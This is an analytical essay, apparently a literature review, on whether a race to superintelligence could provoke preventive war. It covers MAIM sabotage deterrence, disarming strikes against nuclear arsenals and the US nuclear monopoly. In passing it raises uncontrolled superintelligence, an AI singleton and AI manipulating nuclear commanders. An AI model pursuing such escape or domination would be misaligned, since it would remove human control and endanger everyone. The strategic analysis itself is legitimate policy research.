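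Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. They expect states to deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. A state that sought dominance through AI would face covert operations to degrade its model training and, in the extreme case, physical attacks on its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and argue that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers because sabotage is relatively easy.

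In their view, rivals would have a reason to act whether an AI project went well or badly, because a state that built superintelligence and controlled it could dominate everyone else, while a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. The bargaining model does not cover the fear of lost control, because no promise about how a state would use its AI can reassure a rival who fears that nobody will be able to control it.

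Hendrycks and colleagues present their plan as an alternative to three others. They reject a hands-off approach, with no limits on AI developers, chips or models, because it would invite malicious use. They expect a voluntary pause to fail because militaries want the abilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify that others had stopped. They think an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would be easy to see from space and vulnerable to attack, and that China would not wait for it to succeed. To keep mutual sabotage stable, they recommend that governments say clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let others see some of what happens inside them.

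In 2025, the RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison between nuclear deterrence and the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project. The comparison has an important flaw. A state with second-strike capability can wait until it is attacked, but a state that relies on sabotage must act before its rival's project succeeds and may gain nothing by acting late. In a crisis, this would reward whichever state moved first.

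David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, set out changes that MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. One difficulty is deciding when a state has gone too far. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research without human help. But companies are gradually handing this work to AI, so there may be no clear point at which an acceptable project becomes a forbidden one. A government also has little to gain from restraint unless it believes that its rivals will leave its data centres alone if it complies.

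Later in 2025, Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied to critics, arguing in part that the alternatives are worse because "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja did not consider whether a state could deliberately earn such trust.

The bargaining model gives some support to both sides. A campaign of limited sabotage might slow a sudden shift of power enough for the two states to reach an agreement, as in the last row of the table. The threat alone might be enough if each side could see what the other was building, which is the peaceful case that Debs and Monteiro describe. But a developer that expected sabotage would have good reason to harden and hide its AI facilities, as Mueller advises for averting attacks, and the threat would then make projects harder to see. Hendrycks and colleagues'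 claim that states will consider sabotage is more convincing than their claim that the result could be stable.

### Proposals for credible restraint

Mueller suggests that states could reassure their rivals, for instance through transparency or an agreement to share technology, as well as defend AI facilities and threaten retaliation. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could reassure its adversaries of its "restraint", meaning that it would not threaten their survival even if it had AI that made this easy. They call an attack on another country's survival "trampling".

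A promise of restraint might fail for two reasons. A penalty for breaking it that looks large today may look trivial once AI has made the country far richer and stronger. The country's leaders may also change, or the same leaders may want different things once they have overwhelming power.

Some familiar ways of showing good intentions are almost useless here. A government could spend money on a visible gesture, but an aggressive government would pay just as willingly, since it would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack while it built its AI. Public promises are somewhat more credible because a leader who breaks one may suffer for it. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish the breach.

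A more promising option is a deposit that a state would lose if it misbehaved. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country that it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The host would need to act quickly, because a country with such powerful AI might take them back by force.

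The most ambitious proposals would make trampling impossible, either by building AI that refuses to help with it or by designing weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI system refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to confirm that no secret system existed, that a system built to refuse would not help build one that didn't, and that ordinary research by AI had not produced new weapons as a by-product.

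Hardware might help with some of these problems. In *Part III* of a study of AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe adding a secure processor that could prove how a chip had been used or block uses that broke agreed rules. Rivals who did not trust each other could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors would also take random chips apart. If they checked one in every thousand, they would have about a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of a thousand tampered-with chips. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop, which may be too slow for a race that people expect to end sooner. Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility that AGI itself could help countries make binding commitments.

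Patell and Guest recommend modest near-term steps that might together make a difference. American AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could demand a larger role in any decision to strike first and closer oversight of secret weapons programmes. Even these steps carry some risk, since new rules for AI weapons might convince a rival that such weapons were coming.

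A promise of restraint in Patell and Guest's sense may also be too weak to prevent war. In the table's less destructive war, even if the declining state received all the benefits this year, it would prefer peace only if it could also count on about 44 percent of them in later years. A guarantee of survival might be worth far less than that. In the more destructive war, about 11 percent would be enough. A promise not to trample the other state is therefore most likely to work between states that already expect a war to be disastrous, such as two nuclear powers. If one side thinks it would lose little by attacking, the other may have to offer it a substantial share of the gains from AI.

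Fearon's article describes how a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by handing over part of what makes it stronger. In the old European balance of power, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. The idea suits AI fairly well because advanced chips are easier to transfer than territory. A leading state could sell some to its rival or give it access to computing power. Export controls do the opposite, since they are meant to widen the gap. Sharing would do harm, however, if it helped the rival build weapons or made the race faster.

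### Taiwan and smaller wars

A preventive attack may begin with great powers being drawn into a conflict that started elsewhere, rather than with a government deciding to destroy a rival's data centres. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, say that research on AI and war has largely ignored this possibility. They divide direct escalation into four steps: a smaller war breaks out, great powers back opposite sides, their involvement creates pressure to escalate, and efforts to de-escalate fail. The risk is the product of the probabilities of these steps, so moderate changes can compound. If AI raised the likelihood of each of the last three steps by a quarter, the risk would almost double.

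No proxy war of the Cold War grew into a war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the danger was constant and that the superpowers managed it, sometimes only barely. Leaders usually had hours to decide, could talk directly and could deny involvement when they wanted to back down. AI could reduce the time for decisions and fill a crisis with convincing fakes. Kempkey and colleagues point to India and Pakistan, which now have great-power patrons on opposite sides, and to Sudan, where six foreign states are involved. They also expect smaller wars to become testing grounds for military AI. A successful test would show a rival what it was facing. That might settle some dangerous disagreements about relative strength, but it could also convince the rival that it was falling behind.

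Their conclusions are tentative. They judge whether AI would raise or lower each risk but not by how much, and they assume that smaller states and armed groups will get capable AI. They also acknowledge that AI could improve crisis management.

Taiwan is a more direct concern because it makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips. China claimed the island long before those chips mattered, but the chips make the dispute harder to settle. Fearon and Powell both consider bargaining over sources of power, such as the Golan Heights in the dispute between Israel and Syria. Conceding a source of power makes the other side stronger and able to demand more later. If power shifts smoothly as territory changes hands, the two sides can avoid war through a series of small concessions. War becomes likely when a single concession would cause a large jump in power. Gaining control of Taiwan's chip factories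 might cause such a jump, and nobody could hand over the island and its factories piece by piece.

Capturing the factories might not give China the chips, because the factories depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers and might not survive an invasion. But a Chinese government that expected to lose the AI race might see some advantage in stopping production, because this would slow the United States. It would also cut off any chips Chinese companies still got from Taiwan, so the motive would be strongest if China could make enough of its own or had already lost access to Taiwan's.

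## Whether one state could gain a decisive advantage over nuclear-armed rivals

A preventive attack is most tempting if the winner of an AI race could then do whatever it liked to the loser. Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. But the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and nobody has conquered a nuclear-armed state. Anyone who expects AI to give one of them a decisive advantage has to explain how AI would let that country overcome the other's ability to retaliate.

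The usual explanation has four premises:

1. A small lead in AI grows into a large one.
2. The leader turns its AI into military technology before its rivals catch up.
3. The technology stops nuclear-armed rivals from retaliating.
4. The leader uses the technology or threatens to use it.

The first two premises go back to Bostrom's argument that a fast transition could leave rivals no time to catch up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that AI might automate AI research and give the first nation with this ability "an expanding lead" in both attack and defence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest claims about weapons in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He imagines robot factories producing millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones,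 and he thinks the leader could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used. He admits nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow this down.

In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call these views the "dominance doctrine". They point out that the doctrine also assumes the leader can control its own superintelligence; if the leader cannot, the race may have no winner.

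### How a state could dominate without a war

A government able to destroy all of a rival's nuclear forces might never have to do so, because a credible threat could be enough. If both governments knew the attack would succeed, the rival would gain nothing by fighting and might accept terms it would otherwise reject. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, notes that a country unable to retaliate would be at the attacker's mercy.

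Aschenbrenner's own plan is similar. Amadori and colleagues report that he wants the United States to wait until its victory is clear and then offer China a deal. China would accept rules against the spread of superintelligence in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the benefits. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume China would not start a preventive war before the United States reached that point.

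If the leader also stopped every other country from building comparable AI, its position might become permanent. Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making body at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a government, a political movement or an AI, and it would not have to be cruel. Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, suggests that an AI singleton might end war altogether, but might also set off a catastrophic war between those who had one and those still trying to build one.

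Coercion is also difficult, however, because the leader has to convince its rival that the rival's nuclear weapons no longer protect it, and proving this may destroy the advantage. If the leader published the positions of all the rival's submarines, the rival would move them and look for how they had been found. The threat would work only if the rival could not fix the weakness in time. The leader would also have to be willing to carry out the threat, and the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

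### Whether a lead would grow and last

According to the dominance doctrine, once AI does most AI research, the gap between the leader and everyone else can only grow. That depends on how much progress speeds up as AI improves, which is represented by r in the growth equation dA/dt = k × A^r, where A is AI capability. If k is 0.1 a year and two countries follow the same path one year apart, then with r at 1, the leader's AI is always about a tenth more capable than the follower's. With r at 0.5, the leader's advantage shrinks from 7 percent in its tenth year to 5 percent in its nineteenth. The percentage gap widens only if r is above 1, in which case even a one-year lead eventually makes the leader's AI several times as capable.

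A constant gap could still be large if progress were fast enough. If r were 1 and k were 1 instead of 0.1, a state with a one-year lead would always have AI about 2.7 times as capable as its rival's.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) tried to estimate how long a lead would need to be to give a decisive advantage. He argued that a great power 30 years ahead of the others during the industrial era could have taken over the world. If AI made change 10 to 100 times as fast, the equivalent lead would be between three years and just under four months. He later wrote that the argument contained a big mistake, and he never published the improved version he had planned. The industrial-era powers in his example also had no nuclear weapons, so even a sound version of the argument would have little bearing on whether a nuclear-armed rival would have to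 submit.

Another objection is that espionage would make any advantage short-lived, as Rendall and colleagues report some writers expect. Aschenbrenner himself supports this objection. In his summary of *Situational Awareness*, he complains that American AI laboratories treat security as an afterthought and are handing the main secrets of AGI to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". He concludes that the laboratories need much better protection, and until they have it, his first premise is doubtful. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that Chinese leaders might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, then steal the results and put them to better use.

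Spies could not close every gap between a leading country and its rivals, because they can copy models and algorithms but not chips, power stations and factories. A country that ran a stolen model on a tenth of the leader's chips would have about a tenth as many automated researchers. Stolen models also go out of date. If AI made research ten times as fast, a country that stole a new model every six months could, just before each theft, be behind by what used to be five years of progress. The leader might also use its AI to find the spies. Espionage is therefore a strong reason to doubt that one country could gain a decisive lead if progress is gradual, but a much weaker one if there is an intelligence explosion.

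### Fearon on what nuclear weapons protect

Even a lasting lead might not be decisive. In an essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives detailed reasons to doubt that any form of AI, from present-day systems to AGI and superintelligence, would overturn nuclear deterrence.

He starts from Thomas Schelling's point, made in the 1960s, that nuclear weapons are revolutionary mainly because a country can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. In earlier wars, a country's ability to defend itself depended on its soldiers, tanks and aircraft, and ultimately on its population and economy. A nuclear-armed country can lose badly on the battlefield and still do appalling harm to the winner.

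Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of the United States' and 2 percent of China's, and a tiny economy compared with any of theirs. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another. But North Korea's nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but Fearon sees no sign that they have helped it make the Kim family give up its weapons programme.

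North Korea's example is good evidence that wealth and superior armies are not enough to overpower a nuclear state, but weaker evidence that nuclear weapons alone have kept the country safe. Nobody invaded it between the end of the Korean War in 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006, and by then it already had an alliance with China and enough artillery to devastate Seoul. Also, no one has yet had AI that might find and destroy its weapons.

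Fearon does not think nuclear weapons rule out war between great powers. He compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid the side with the better army. For example, Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

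AI might still bring smaller gains, such as helping a country seize territory that its rival did not regard as vital. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. If one side could also block all its rival's cyberattacks while disabling the rival's communications, its conventional forces might have a large advantage for a while, though Fearon does not know whether this is realistic.

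### Destroying every nuclear weapon at once

A state that wanted to escape retaliation might find and destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons, disable the networks that command them, or shoot down the missiles after launch. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, assessed these possibilities in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours and concluded that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence.

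The attacker would have to strike submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Suppose there are 100 such targets, and the outcome of each strike is independent of the others. If the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each target, its chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. At 99.9 percent for each target, the chance rises to about 90 percent. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.99 percent for each target.

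An attacker that misjudged the reliability of each weapon by less than one percentage point could therefore misjudge the whole strike's chance of success by more than fifty. Fearon points out that the attacker could never test the operation. A disarming strike would happen once, against an enemy trying to prevent it, whereas engineers can improve an air traffic system by running it every day. Even for a single weapon, showing with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand attempts would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. Those tests would still not show how the weapon performs against an enemy's real submarines.

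Smaller arsenals are much more vulnerable. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of ten independent targets would have about a 90 percent chance of destroying them all. An AI lead might therefore undermine North Korea's deterrent long before it threatened Russia's.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. A single failure could disable many weapons if they all relied on the same command network, warning system or software. Suppose the attacker first tries to disable the command network, and that success would prevent any surviving weapon from being fired. If the attempt fails, the attacker still has to destroy all 100 targets.

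| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of no retaliation without a network attack | If the network attack works half the time | If it works 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 50% | 95% |
| 99% | 37% | 68% | 97% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 95% | 99.5% |

In the first row, a physical attack that would almost certainly fail on its own becomes likely to succeed if a reliable attack on the command network comes first. The command network is therefore one of the most important things for a nuclear power to protect.

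Fearon doubts that the network would stay disabled. The attacker would have to destroy the rival's weapons or overthrow its government before the rival restored communications. Governments can also keep the relevant computers off outside networks and use printed tables of random codes. Isolating the computers helps but doesn't fully protect them. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges even though the plant's control systems were not connected to the internet.

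Some weapons don't need a working network. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. Arrangements like this reduce the damage from a single failure, but they give a few officers enormous responsibility.

Shared failures can hurt the attacker too. If there is a 5 percent chance that a flaw in the attacker's own software ruins the whole operation, its chance of success cannot exceed 95 percent, however accurate its missiles are. Such a failure could leave nearly all the enemy's weapons intact. If the attack on each target instead had an independent 99 percent chance of success, no more than three targets would survive in about 98 percent of cases. A strike with a higher chance of destroying every target could therefore also have a higher risk of leaving nearly all of them intact.

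### Missile defence and other ways to deliver a bomb

Pimpale explains in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that an attacker could tolerate a few surviving weapons if its missile defences could shoot down whatever they launched. Suppose each of 100 targets carries one warhead, the attacker destroys each target with 99 percent probability, and its defences stop nine in ten of the remaining warheads. Those defences raise its chance of suffering no nuclear explosion from 37 to 90 percent.

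The result is very different for submarines because each can carry dozens of warheads. If one submarine with 80 warheads survived and fired them all, the same defences would let about eight through. An attacker would have to find almost every submarine or build far better defences.

Aschenbrenner expects AI to provide defences against nuclear missiles, partly because robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Fearon replies that rivals would design weapons to defeat these defences. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys can multiply the number of objects a defence must track. Russia has already responded to American missile defence by developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo.

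A country could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities in advance or release underwater drones near its ports. Fearon argues that if drug traffickers can get huge quantities of contraband across a border, a government could probably do the same with a few bombs. He mentions Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields with drones smuggled deep into the country. But that attack hit nuclear-capable bombers, so it also shows how cheap drones could help destroy a nuclear force.

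Hiding bombs would be a dangerous way to preserve deterrence. Someone might steal one, an accident might set one off, or the other government might find one during a crisis and assume an attack had begun. Fearon accepts that an arms race to restore second-strike capability could be risky as well as expensive. His argument shows that a determined state could probably keep the ability to retaliate, but not that it could do so safely.

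### What no intelligence could do

Fearon thinks it is more useful to ask what superintelligence could not do than to imagine what it could. No AI will travel faster than light. It also could not predict a choice that had not been made. If a general decides where to attack by tossing a coin in private, an AI cannot know the result until the order goes out, because it has no access to the tiny physical details that determine how the coin lands.

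Complexity also limits what AI could predict. Fearon doubts that AI could predict next week's lottery numbers, whether it will rain in Beijing on a particular day far in the future, or whether a future war would become nuclear. Whether a war becomes nuclear depends on countless interactions that nobody can observe. Better simulations might help, but a government could not easily tell whether they were accurate or badly misleading.

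He also stresses how hard it is to coordinate people. Even if AI designed a brilliant drone swarm, people who disagree about their goals and withhold information would have to make thousands of decisions before armed forces could use it. He mentions the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining individual preferences into a group decision can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions.

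These limits are real, but not all of them protect a nuclear arsenal. A submarine captain can choose a route at random, but an enemy with good enough sensors could locate the submarine without predicting its route. Arrow's theorem is also of little help, because it applies only where no single person dictates the result, and armed forces often let one person do so. Robots and AI workers might also reduce the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs. Coordination problems are a better reason to expect delay than to think a disarming strike impossible.

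In his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, the RAND analyst Edward Geist argues more specifically that even an extremely powerful computer could not reliably perform the sensor fusion needed to find hidden weapons. Sensor fusion means combining signals from many sensors and deciding which come from the same object. The possible combinations multiply too fast as the number of signals grows, and the defender can make the task harder by adding decoys and false signals. Fearon summarises this argument and broadly accepts it. In a 2025 paper, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, Geist and Alvin Moon discuss how computational complexity and the laws of physics limit AGI more generally.

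A problem that is intractable in general can still be solvable in particular cases. Predicting how a protein folds is intractable in some standard mathematical models, yet AlphaFold does it well for many real proteins. AI might likewise make good estimates of where submarines are. But a disarming strike leaves very little room for error, and a defender, unlike a protein, can use decoys. Geist's argument gives stronger reason to doubt that AI would enable a reliable strike on a large, well-hidden arsenal than to doubt that it would help an attacker at all.

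### Answers to Fearon

Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine. Before modern medicine, people could hardly have imagined viruses, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They suggest that humans speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

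This is a fair warning against certainty, but not a particular reason to expect a disarming weapon. Fearon compares unrestricted speculation about AGI to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the people in charge of nuclear weapons, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among anyone's five biggest problems. He argues that if AI could do anything that physics allows, racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. The case for getting superintelligence first therefore weakens as its expected power grows.

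A more practical difficulty for Fearon is whether the defender would have time to adapt. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, China and the United States might be able to hide their missile submarines in large lakes, an idea he credits to a colleague. But a government could not move a submarine fleet into a lake quickly. It might also have to deal with better sensors, better missile defences and new cyberattacks at once, while its own research moved more slowly than its rival's. The leading state would need time to build its weapons too, and a large programme might give the defender warning, though an attack that relied on software might not.

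A false belief that a country's weapons are vulnerable could also be dangerous. A leader who wrongly thought a first strike would succeed might attempt one, though Fearon thinks this unlikely because few leaders would see enough to gain. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. On this point he largely agrees with Rendall and colleagues, though they disagree about what AI could really do.

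Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the United States, China and Russia are already trying to upgrade their arsenals because they see gaps in their deterrents. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that both technological progress and beliefs about it can affect how much risk countries take in adding AI to their nuclear forces.

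Fearon recommends making second-strike forces harder to destroy, which would help whether the threat was real or imagined. Decoys and better-protected communications are safer ways to do this than extra missiles, because they mainly help a country survive an attack. Extra missiles could also help it carry one out, so a frightened rival might respond by building more of its own.

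## What the history of new weapons shows

The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. Fearon's case against a decisive advantage assumes that the weaker side could destroy some of the stronger side's cities, and in those four years no country could do that to the United States. That makes the monopoly our closest test of what a state does with a sudden, one-sided lead. The United States neither conquered the Soviet Union nor made it submit, but how reassuring that is about AI depends on why it didn't.

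### A few bombs and fewer bombers

The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official count. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists higher numbers, but both show most of the growth in the last two years.

| Year | Bombs, official count | Explosive power in megatons, official count | Bombs, Gartner's count |
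|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

These bombs were hard to use. At first, the only way to deliver one was by B-29 bomber, and each plane carried a single bomb (Norris 2013, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*). According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, the Air Force had only about 30 suitably modified bombers in mid-1948, and 39 men needed more than two days to assemble each bomb. The war plan approved that December called for dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities, but the United States had only about 50 bombs. The United States could not have carried out the plan until sometime in 1949, the year its nuclear monopoly ended.

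Few Americans knew how many atomic bombs their country had. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put nuclear weapons under civilian control. He asked whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs" and said that only a few officials knew. Stalin's spies inside the atomic programme may have given him a better idea of the number than most of Congress had.

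### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons, on conditions. A committee of officials and scientists proposed that an international body control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear activity. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations that June, adding that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would surrender its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and inspection afterwards. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb.

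The order mattered because whichever government acted first would have had to trust the other. Under Baruch's terms, the Soviet Union would have stopped its own programme and opened its territory while the United States still had bombs. Under Soviet terms, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could inspect Soviet laboratories. Neither side had a solution to this commitment problem.

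*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe blame its failure on growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They contrast it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

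Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a deal once the United States has clearly won the AI race has a similar weakness. China would have to accept permanent inferiority in return for a promise. The Soviet Union refused such an offer because it expected to catch up, and China would probably refuse too unless it had lost hope of catching up.

Zaidi and Dafoe also find the episode encouraging, because the shock of the bomb led powerful people between 1944 and 1951 to consider ideas that would normally have seemed naive, including giving up the monopoly. A similar shock from AI might briefly make ambitious agreements possible, though a shock that large could also be a catastrophe.

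### Who wanted to attack first

Some Americans wanted to use the bomb before the Soviet Union had one. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows that they often described an attack as defence. A report on the bombing of Japan, written mainly by General Orvil Anderson, argued that an enemy commits an act of war simply by building a force intended to destroy the United States. In December 1947 a board chaired by Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported on the atomic tests at Bikini. It recommended that the United States be ready to strike before an enemy could inflict significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that President Truman should consider this, and bracketed the relevant paragraphs so that he would notice them.

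Preventive war also had civilian supporters. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon, names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those who saw a case for confronting Stalin while the American nuclear monopoly lasted. Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," and he never adopted the idea.

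Some of the loudest public calls for preventive war came only after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The government disowned his speech. Soon afterwards Anderson recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the head of the Air Force removed him from his post. Time's *Background For War* (1950) set out the reasoning that American superiority would never be so great again, because a couple of hundred Soviet bombs could destroy the centres of American industry however many more bombs the United States had.

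The main study of this thinking is *A Wasting Asset* (1988–89) by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, which covers 1949 to 1954. He found that fear of a shifting nuclear balance affected much of American strategy and that officials took preventive war more seriously than most historians had realised. Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012), in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*, discuss a later book in which he extends the argument. Richard Betts praises Trachtenberg for admitting that the evidence changed his mind about how common the motive for preventive war was, but finds him a little too sympathetic to that motive. Jost Dülffer replies that such an attack, which never happened, was only ever a secondary option.

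Both could be right. Theories of preventive war predict that a state will be tempted to attack as its advantage starts to disappear. Many Americans were tempted, but the people who could have ordered an attack chose not to.

### Why the monopoly was not decisive

A shortage of bombs explains much of why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in 1946 and 1947, but far less of why it held back in the years that followed. By the official count, the United States had 299 bombs in 1950 and 1,169 in 1953, while the Soviet Union had far fewer and could hardly reach American cities. If numbers had been the only obstacle, the early 1950s would have been a better time to attack than any year of the American nuclear monopoly.

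American officers also doubted that the bombing would work. In May 1949 a committee led by Air Force General Hubert Harmon examined the plan to bomb 70 cities. Gentile reports that the committee expected the attack to destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry without breaking the public's will, and thought it might even unite the Soviet people. The Soviet Union could not retaliate against American cities, but in the meantime its army could have overrun much of Western Europe, including Paris. American allies were in effect hostages throughout the monopoly.

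According to the Office of Net Assessment study, the most important reason was probably a strong moral aversion to starting wars. Truman would have needed the Soviet Union to look like the aggressor, and the first large communist attack across an agreed line came in Korea in June 1950, after the monopoly had ended. An article published that March by the U.S. Naval Institute (1950) also predicted that civilian leaders would respect the "old fashioned American inhibition against initiating war". Naval officers had their own reasons to say this, because they were competing with the Air Force for money and disliked its plans for atomic bombing.

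It is hard to tell how much moral restraint mattered because Truman never had to choose between his principles and an easy victory. He thought an attack on the Soviet Union would be wrong, but it would also have been long, bloody and uncertain. We don't know what he would have done with a thousand bombs, fast bombers and no Soviet army in Germany, or what Stalin would have done with a nuclear monopoly.

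American leaders also misjudged how much time they had. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb eight weeks later. Some people had been more accurate, including General Albert Wedemeyer, who warned in January 1947 that the Soviet Union would have atomic weapons within a few years. A government that expects its advantage to last has little reason to hurry. This suggests that a country leading in AI might also lose its advantage through complacency, though a government that believed its lead was about to end could be more dangerous.

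The American nuclear monopoly also gave Truman little power to coerce the Soviet Union. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, he expected a great geopolitical advantage from it but did not foresee that Stalin would see the bombing of Japan as an anti-Soviet act and react so strongly. In 1948 communists took over Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The bomb may have made Stalin more cautious, since he did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied the city, but nobody can show that it did.

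I think Soviet forces in Europe were the most important factor, because they made an attack look likely to bring heavy losses throughout the American nuclear monopoly. The scarcity of atomic bombs was the second most important, but only until about 1949.

The United States took about four years to turn its nuclear breakthrough into a force that could carry out its plans, and the Soviet Union took about four years to catch up. A state with a lead in AI would also be racing to use its advantage before losing it. The result could be different if AI sped up the building of weapons as well as their design, or if the lead grew by itself, which the nuclear monopoly didn't.

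### How often states attack a rival's programme

Truman's restraint was a single decision. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, examines cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to do either when they had fought the other country before, when that country was highly autocratic, and when the two countries' foreign-policy interests diverged. Many of the attacks took place in wars that had begun for other reasons, such as the Second World War and the Iran-Iraq War. In peacetime, governments that considered an attack usually decided against it.

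The Soviet Union came close to attacking China in 1969. The two countries' troops fought on their border in March, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviets destroyed China's nuclear facilities. The Americans discouraged the idea. China had tested its first nuclear bomb five years earlier and might have been able to retaliate, and its huge army could have drawn the Soviet Union into a long war. China agreed to talks that autumn, so the threat may have achieved something that an attack would not have.

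Israel did attack Iraq's Osirak reactor, in June 1981. The Office of Net Assessment study compares the international reaction with that to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when most states accepted an American blockade meant to keep out Soviet nuclear missiles. In 1981 even the United States voted to condemn Israel. The study suggests that the reaction to Israel was harsher partly because it had used violence rather than only threatening it, and partly because it had less sympathy abroad. The raid destroyed the reactor, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later argued from Iraqi sources that it led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret and much more determined weapons programme.

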